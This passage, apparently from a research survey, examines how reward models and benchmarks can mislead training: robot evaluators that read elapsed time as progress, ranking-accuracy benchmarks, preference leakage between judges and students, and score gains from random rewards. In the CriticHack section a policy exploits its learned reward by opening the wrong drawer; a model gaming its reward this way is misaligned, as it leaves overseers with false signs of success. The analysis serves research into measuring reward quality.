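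A clean test would give several methods the same clips on the same tasks, once with scripted labels and once with human ones. Metcalf and colleagues studied whether scripted labels can stand in for human ones in a 2024 paper with 50 participants, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning? It's Complicated*. Muslimani and Taylor cite it for discrepancies between preference-learning algorithms when people, rather than a simulated teacher, give the feedback. Their own experiments used both kinds of label only on the cart task. Their method still outperformed PEBBLE there with human labels, but the human study compared only those two methods, and participants had received advice on which clips to prefer.

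## Robot reward models that read elapsed time as progress

A scripted teacher needs a reward function, but a real robot in a kitchen doesn't come with one, so someone has to write one for each task. For putting a bowl on a plate, the reward might combine the distance between the two with a check that the bowl is resting on the plate and the gripper is open. Many robotics researchers now want to replace these hand-written rewards with one general evaluator, built on a vision–language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input. The evaluator receives a video and an instruction and returns a score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing reward engineering for each task with evaluation that works across tasks.

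The evaluator still needs labels to learn its scores from. *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) built a set of preference labels "without human annotations" by running a script for each simulated task. A complete run ranks above one that stops halfway, which ranks above random movement. The labels therefore depend on a program that can already do the training tasks. Another very common source of labels, and one that is easier to obtain, is the time at which each frame appears in a demonstration.

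### Labelling frames by time

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, present a way to teach robots new tasks "solely from language instructions". At its core is this recipe:

1. Collect successful demonstrations. They used about five for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from a public dataset called Open-X.
2. Label frame t of a video with T frames as t/T, so the scores rise evenly to 1.
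3. Pair some videos with the wrong instruction and label all their frames 0.
4. Fit a network R, which sees the instruction z and every frame so far, by minimising Σ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)², where o′ is a video that doesn't match the instruction.
5. Let the robot practise a new task with R as its reward at each step, plus a bonus when it succeeds.

In the experiments, a human supervisor decided when the robot had succeeded, so language wasn't the only input.

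Step 2 is a feedback model, even though it contains no formula for human choice, because it assumes that the demonstrator gets closer to the goal at a steady rate. It therefore assigns as much progress to a one-second pause as to one second of movement. Zhang and colleagues write that the demonstrations "are assumed to be successful and of high-quality", but even an optimal demonstrator may spend half a video lining up a difficult grasp.

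Suppose a demonstrator has a robot put a cup on a shelf, drops the cup on the way, picks it up again and finishes. The task has four parts (reach the cup, grip it, carry it to the shelf, release it there), and the task state is the share of them that currently holds:

| Frame | What it shows | Time label | Task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper reaches the cup | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | The gripper holds the cup at the shelf | 0.4 | 0.75 |
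| 3 | The cup is back on the table after a fall | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | The gripper holds the cup again | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | The cup is on the shelf | 1.0 | 1 |

The label rises by 0.2 when the cup falls, just as it does when the cup reaches the shelf. A network that correctly scored frame 3 as 0 would have a squared error of 0.36 on that frame. Advantage-weighted regression, the algorithm from the D4RL tests, can use such scores to weight each recorded action by exp(v′ − v), where v and v′ are the scores before and after the action. Scores based on the task state would give the fall a weight of 0.47 and the carry before it a weight of 1.65. The time labels give every action the same weight, as a zero reward would, so the robot learns to copy the fall as much as the carry.

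### What the frame-order test measures

The usual test of these evaluators is value-order correlation, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. This measure compares the ranking of frames by predicted progress with their order in time, on a scale from −1 to 1. A perfect evaluator and a clock both score 1 on a demonstration without mistakes. On the cup video, the clock still scores 1, but an evaluator that reported the task state exactly would score 0.5.

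Ma and colleagues intend the test for expert videos, and they treat a low correlation on other videos as a sign of poor quality. This works only if the scores depend on what the video shows. When they gave a VLM the frames in order, its scores tended to rise steadily whether the video showed a success or a failure. They also note that the test suits tasks whose frames have a single natural order, unlike wiping and stirring.

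Zhang and colleagues found that a network can do better on this test while producing worse rewards. When they gave their network the position of every frame instead of only the first, its correlation with frame order on new demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the correlation for its ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They suspect that the network had learned to predict rising rewards whatever the video showed.

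### Twenty-seven evaluators on real robot videos

In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods into five families by what each estimates: whether the task is done (12 methods); how far along it is (29); which of two attempts, states or actions is better (23); the attempt's stage, remaining time or expected return (26); or a combination of these (24). They then test 27 evaluators on RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies, so their failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, and which camera views showed enough to judge it.

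Four contrast suites separate the task state from cues that normally accompany it:

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that cleans the table |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Achievement later lost | The robot shelves books, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score |
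| Decisive view missing | The camera doesn't show the inside of the drawer | Decline to judge |

The best evaluators are good at ranking whole attempts. In 28 tasks whose attempts differed in completeness, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time. Flora-Rewarder, a model built for robots, did so 75% of the time, and choosing at random would do so 44% of the time. When Liang and colleagues kept only the 10% of attempts with the highest final scores from Robometer, another specialised model, all were full successes, compared with 47% of a random selection.

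Step-by-step scores are much less reliable. For each second in which the task state changed, the benchmark asks whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. The F1 for falls combines the share of real falls that the evaluator detects with the share of its predicted falls that are real, and 1 is perfect:

| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time | Agreement with final completeness | F1 for falls |
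|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

The clock scores higher than every evaluator in the first column, even though it doesn't use the video. The column still has some value, since in about two thirds of the pairs of specialised evaluators, the one with the higher correlation was also at least as good at detecting falls. But RoboReward has a high correlation and almost never detects a fall. On videos with a setback or an incomplete ending, the scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the task state.

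About half of the 1,702 falls in the test occur at the end of a failed attempt, when the benchmark withdraws the temporary credit its rules had given for trying. An evaluator that never gave such credit would miss both the rise and the fall, and penalizing it for that seems harsh. Falls caused by a dropped object or a failed release are less debatable, yet the general-purpose VLMs detected only 12–39% of them when shown the whole video. They detected at most 6% of the falls that followed a placement at the wrong destination, which looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction.

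The same problem affects final scores. For 34 failed attempts from the first two suites, Liang and colleagues counted how often the final score reached the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. It did so in 3% of cases for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut, the specialised model that was best at detecting falls from a single camera.

When the camera hid the decisive evidence, 24 of 26 evaluators judged the direction of change less accurately. Liang and colleagues also tested 22 views that showed nothing of the task. Six of the seven general-purpose VLMs still reported progress in 55–99% of cases when asked to compare consecutive frames from these views. No evaluator could report that it lacked evidence, partly because the prompt for this comparison required +1 or −1 and explicitly ruled out abstaining. When the same VLMs scored whole videos from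 0 to 100, their scores stayed nearly constant on these views, which is probably the best answer available to them.

### Shuffled, rewound and failed attempts

Ma and colleagues address this by shuffling the frames. The VLM sees the first frame, then the rest in random order, and estimates the completion percentage of each, so it can't rely on giving each frame a higher estimate than the last. They treated an attempt as successful if sorting the frames by estimate roughly restored their original order. On six simulated two-armed tasks, this was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% when they asked the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded.

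Shuffling may matter less with newer models. On RRM-Bench-1K, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had an F1 score for detecting falls of 0.240 with shuffled frames, 0.305 with ordered frames and 0.329 with pairs of frames. The prompts for ordered frames and pairs also included a warning against treating elapsed time as progress, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling.

Zhang and colleagues instead create artificial setbacks. They cut a demonstration at a random frame, play some of the preceding frames backwards and label them with decreasing progress. If the cut comes just after the robot grips a cup, the reversed frames look roughly like the robot dropping it. When trained without these clips, the network still ordered its training demonstrations perfectly, but the correlation for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

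On eight new simulated tasks, robots trained with the resulting reward succeeded 79% of the time, roughly double the rate of the best alternative. Robots trained on the success bonus alone hardly ever succeeded, so nearly all of the gain came from the learned reward. However, rewound clips imitate real failures imperfectly, because a dropped cup falls and may roll away, whereas a rewound clip shows the gripper carrying the cup back to the table.

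Using real failures avoids this, but as Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robometer*, progress labels "become ill-defined and costly to annotate for failed attempts". They keep the time-based labels t/T for expert videos, but for failed attempts they train the model only to rank them below successful ones. This let them train on more than a million recordings, including many failures. In their own tests, the model was 32% better (in relative terms) than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poorer ones.

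On RRM-Bench-1K, Robometer detected 55% of the drops in progress that followed the loss of an achievement, among the best results for these cases. Yet on three quarters of the videos with setbacks or incomplete endings, its scores followed elapsed time more closely than the task state. This may be because it learns how whole attempts rank from comparisons, but still learns about the steps in between mostly from time labels. VLAC-Cut detected only 15% of lost achievements, even though its training data include annotated failures and recoveries. *RoboValue* (2026), another benchmark, describes two newer approaches. ReTVL models how progress falls and recovers around retries, and DenseReward is trained on synthetic physical failures.

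None of this addresses what an evaluator should do when it can't see the outcome. The ProgressLM model can output "unanswerable", but Liang, Lin and colleagues explain that this response indicates a mismatch between the video and a reference demonstration, not a missing view. They did not test ProgressLM.

### Behaviour that people reject

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three evaluators with people's judgements of real robots. The evaluators' scores matched people's choice of the better of two attempts in 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three evaluators' scores kept rising. Some of the disagreement may come from Tian and colleagues adding up the scores of all the frames, which can favour the slower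 of two attempts.

They then gave examples of failures to one evaluator, which used GPT-5 with Ma and colleagues' method. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. These examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

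### Training a policy against the score

Errors like these matter more when a policy trains on the score. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using a frozen copy of Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion record.

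The usual checks, success rate and ranking accuracy, would both have missed this. The success rate rose, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, but most failures in the data were of other kinds. The result follows from the formula DPO starts from, in which training multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(r/τ). Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures became more common.

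Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that needs only a few hundred labelled attempts by the untrained policy. The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. They also found a fix, which was to put every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position after each simulated attempt, render the images again and score the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1. The fix requires a simulator and a way to tell which objects the instruction names.

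Liang, Lin and colleagues defend a more limited use of these evaluators. They argue that choosing among finished attempts or filtering recordings for imitation only requires ranking them in the right order. Sun and colleagues defend reward models on much the same grounds. RoboReward almost never detects a fall, but 93% of the attempts it ranked in the top tenth were complete successes. Step-by-step training needs much more accurate scores, because it pushes the policy towards behaviour that the evaluator overrates.

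The defence is sound for many uses, but judging the whole attempt doesn't by itself make a final score safe. Luo and colleagues' policy trained on Robometer's estimate of success at the last frame, not on its step-by-step progress, and still learned to open the wrong drawer. Filtering would have trouble with the same attempts, because Robometer would pick a success over a wrong-drawer failure only slightly more often than chance. Its good record as a filter therefore depends on such failures being rare.

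## Language-model benchmarks and what their gains depend on

Ranking accuracy did not reveal that training on Robometer would teach a robot arm to open the wrong drawers. Researchers also usually score reward models for language models by ranking accuracy, which has a similar weakness there. Reported gains can also depend on a grader that is related to the source of the training data, or on a benchmark where scores rise even when the reward is random.

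### What reward-model benchmarks measure

RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, consists of prompts with two answers, one labelled as better. The reward model scores each answer separately, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the better answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six domains, the model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ranks the right answer above any particular wrong one 90% of the time would pick it out of four only 73% of the time (0.9³), if its mistakes were independent. One domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming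 a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it does at best-of-N selection, which means returning the highest-scoring of N answers. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven existing benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

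The benchmark score was much less useful for RLHF. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, a version of the open model Tulu 3, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave poor results. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data.

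That held only if the reward model had the same lineage as the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though it had a top benchmark score and both models descend from the same base model. Training the reward model on a different set of prompts also hurt. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good RLHF but "not sufficient", and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

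### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of this gap. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. The relevant quantity is the reward variance under the current policy,

Var(r) = Σ π(y)·(r(y) − r̄)²,

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y and r̄ is the average reward of its answers. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable parameter, and one step of training changes that parameter in proportion to π(y)·(r(y) − r̄). If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the policy hardly moves.

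Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C equally often and almost never gives D, which is gibberish. Both of these reward models use the full scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| D | Almost 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X ranks all six pairs correctly, while Y reverses B and C, which gives it an accuracy of 83%. But almost all of X's scale is used to separate gibberish from everything else. X's variance under this policy is about 0.0003, compared with 0.107 for Y, and the first step of training raises the average true reward ten times as fast with Y as with X.

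X is the better model for best-of-N selection because, as Sun and colleagues argued, only the order of the answers matters. With N = 2, Y picks the wrong answer whenever the policy samples B and C, which happens 22% of the time. This is consistent with the high correlation on RewardBench 2.

For RLHF, they prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by 10. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while an almost entirely inaccurate one can improve it quickly if it gives a high score to one good answer. Because the variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. This might be one reason why lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues'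 experiments, although those experiments don't test it.

The theory assumes exact gradients and, for some results, the simple kind of policy described above, so Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. They made one perfectly accurate by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. With longer training, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner and sometimes began to make the policy worse.

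The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to including the squeezed reward, and Razin and colleagues say it would not hold for every set of reward models. The "true" reward was itself a reward model, ArmoRM. Some algorithms may reduce the problem. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. In the example, this would cancel X's disadvantage, though Razin and colleagues say their theory's implications also apply to GRPO.

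### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write an explanation before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that are almost equally accurate. They chose correctly on 87.9% and 88.5% of pairs made from RewardBench 2, and their scores on two other benchmarks were within a point of each other. The paper then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

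They attribute the difference to spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct choices whose explanation misses the real reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but gives the answer's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, spurious correctness was 20.1% for Qwen3-14B and 36.7% for RRM-32B.

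Lai and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that required both the right choice and the right explanation. Two 8-billion-parameter judges had similar accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs, at 89.2% and 89.8%. The one trained on choices alone raised the policy's average score from 53.9 to 57.6, and the one trained on explanations as well raised it to 59.7. Across all the judges used to train the policy, its final score correlated at 0.38 with accuracy on these pairs and at 0.92 with the share of pairs where both the choice and the explanation were right.

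The correlation of 0.92 comes from only a handful of judges, most of them versions of the same two Qwen3 models, and with so few points a single collapsed policy can largely determine the result. The measure also relies heavily on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's explanation matched them. When Gemini 3 Pro took the test itself, it had the lowest rate of spurious correctness in the comparison, at 1.7%. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, but a judge that reasons soundly and differently from Gemini could still score worse than it deserves.

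Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report that their benchmark predicts the results of training better than earlier ones for personal preferences. Each of its pairs contains two good answers to a user's question, only one of which meets that user's particular requirements. The best reward model they tested chose correctly in at most 76% of pairs in any subject area. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and then by the quality of the answers that each produced through best-of-16 selection or PPO:

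| Benchmark | Rank correlation, best-of-16 | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

These correlations are higher than the alternatives but still low. Six models ranked at random would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time and 0.26 about a third of the time. Ma, Gao and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only six models. The comparison also favours their benchmark, because the final answers were to the benchmark's own questions and a language model graded them by the same personal requirements used to build the pairs. The comparison does not include RewardBench 2.

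### Simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator for RLHF research that used language models in place of human annotators. Its 13 simulated annotators were different combinations of language models and prompts. Their labels reflected a mix of preferences, as the pooled labels of real annotators do. The simulator also flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. A thousand labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

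Dubois and colleagues checked their simulator against people more thoroughly than most researchers do. Without the random flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. They also ran several training methods twice, once with simulated labels and grading and once with human labels and grading. The two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 after excluding models such as GPT-4 that the researchers had not trained.

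The random flips made the simulation more realistic. With human labels, continuing to optimise the learned reward eventually made the answers worse, and the noisy simulator reproduced this. Labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the noisy labels did, but training on them didn't produce the decline. A researcher relying on them would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer.

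The simulator could rank methods, but this didn't mean that a model trained in it would please people. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 37% | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 47% | 43% |
| PPO on labels from GPT-4 with one prompt | – | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | – | 55% |

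With simulated labels and simulated judges, PPO appeared to gain ten points. Human judges saw no improvement in the best model trained on the simulated labels, although PPO gained eleven points when it was trained on human labels. The simulation was therefore right that PPO works as a method, but wrong that the model it trained had improved.

### When the judge is related to the training data

The annotators and the judges in that simulation were the same models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied how a language model grades a "student" model trained on the judge's own output or a related model's. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The students started from versions of Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-14B without instruction tuning, because that tuning might already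 have introduced another model's preferences. The same three models then judged the students' answers in pairs.

For students i and j, let W(i,i) be how often student i wins according to its own teacher, and W(i,j) how often it wins according to the other student's teacher. With Aᵢ as the average of these two rates, the leakage score is

½ × [(W(i,i) − Aᵢ)/Aᵢ + (W(j,j) − Aⱼ)/Aⱼ].

Suppose each judge picks its own student as the winner 60% of the time and the other student 40%. Each student's win rate then averages 50% across the two judges. The 60% from its own judge is 20% above that average, so the score is 20%. If two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other.

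| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how much the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama, disagree in favour of their own students. It would not detect a bias they share, so the last row doesn't show that they were fair judges.

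Li and colleagues ran further tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage was largest when the teacher and the judge were the same model, and almost as large, at 19–22%, when the teacher had learned from the judge's answers. It dropped to 8.9% when the teacher and judge were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from different series made by the same company. Leakage also rose with the share of synthetic answers in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. In separate tests, the smallest students showed the most leakage. Leakage was greater for subjective tasks such as writing than for mathematics.

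The 23.6% score comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the student imitates the teacher's answers. The score was 5.2% when the teacher only labelled pairs of answers and the student learned from them by DPO. The DPO setup is closer to reward learning, so the headline figures probably overstate the problem for methods that learn from comparisons alone. However, many developers use both kinds of training, often with the same strong model for each.

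The judges identified their own students' answers about as well as chance, so they apparently didn't favour them by recognising them. But a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy, so the training had left some trace. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges therefore seem to reward a familiar style, which a student can acquire without becoming more useful.

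### Gains from random rewards

A score can also rise when the training signal contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the automatic check in RLVR with rewards that had little or no relation to the right answer. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards, so nearly three quarters of that improvement did not require checking answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

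This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage,

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of those rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a coin toss sets each reward, every answer has an average advantage of zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in RLVR, express this with the factor

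J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

which scales the useful signal when errors are random. A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J = 0 and the theory predicts no learning. Some experiments agree with it. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B learned almost as well as usual when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and learned nothing when half were.

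### Three explanations

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the model. Let ρ be the new probability of a token (a short unit of text) divided by its old one. GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

so a positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and a negative one stops lowering it once ρ falls below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.1 reaches its upper limit at 0.12. A token that starts at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the rule can restrain only its falls. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, according to Gupta and Joshi, this habit was a code-like style of reasoning, which happened to go with correct answers. In a model with less useful habits, the same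 bias would not help.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that the model had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and measured how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
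| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is very strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the memorisation idea, hypothesising that training with such rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

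Wu and colleagues tested whether memorisation explains the gains by generating new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that mathematical strength can't explain the gains, since a strong model should have gained from random rewards on the new problems too. This conclusion goes a little too far, because long calculations test a narrower skill than MATH-500 does, and random rewards may bring out habits that help with competition problems but not with arithmetic.

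Wu and colleagues also found that part of the apparent gain came from a low baseline, because Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, substantially lowered the base models' scores. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved this model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardised ones, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves alone.

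The other possible explanation is that strong models gain from random rewards whether or not they have seen the test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. Lower entropy makes a model give its most likely answers more often, which could improve its performance if those answers are usually right and harm it if they aren't. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the case for model strength rests on evidence that the clipping bias is too small to act as a training signal, and on gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

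*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) also makes it harder to treat the effect as peculiar to Qwen. It trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts where a string of random tokens replaced the question. When the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. The model couldn't have learned any mathematics from these prompts, so the instruction must have brought out a way of answering that it already had, and some of the random updates reinforced it. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

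This result shows that training can raise a score without an informative reward or a real question, but not whether the model recalls answers or works them out. More than one explanation could also hold, since clipping could explain why random updates have a direction, and memorised answers or a good style of reasoning could explain why that direction raises scores. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

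### What a random reward controls for

Since RLVR doesn't learn its reward, these experiments are a control for the benchmark, like a zero reward on Hopper, and not a test of RLHF. They set the level that any new reward has to beat. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones. A learned reward that raised it by 25 points would seem to achieve 86% of the gain from correct rewards. Measured from the random-reward result, it would achieve only 47% of the remaining gain, (25 − 21.4)/(29.1 − 21.4).

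A random-reward control matters most for methods said to need no correct answers. Test-time reinforcement learning, for example, uses the model's own most common answer as the label. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2. The reward carries information, since 92% of the rewards were right at the start of training even though only 37% of the labels were. But the model can complete a fifth of the AIME problems from memory, so without a random-reward run it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the labels.

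Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one family, adding random rewards and rewards for format alone as baselines, and using benchmarks newer than the model. A random-reward baseline would also be informative for RLHF. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, very different reward models raised the policy's score by about six points. The weakest reward models did worse, which suggests that the reward mattered, but a run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on it.
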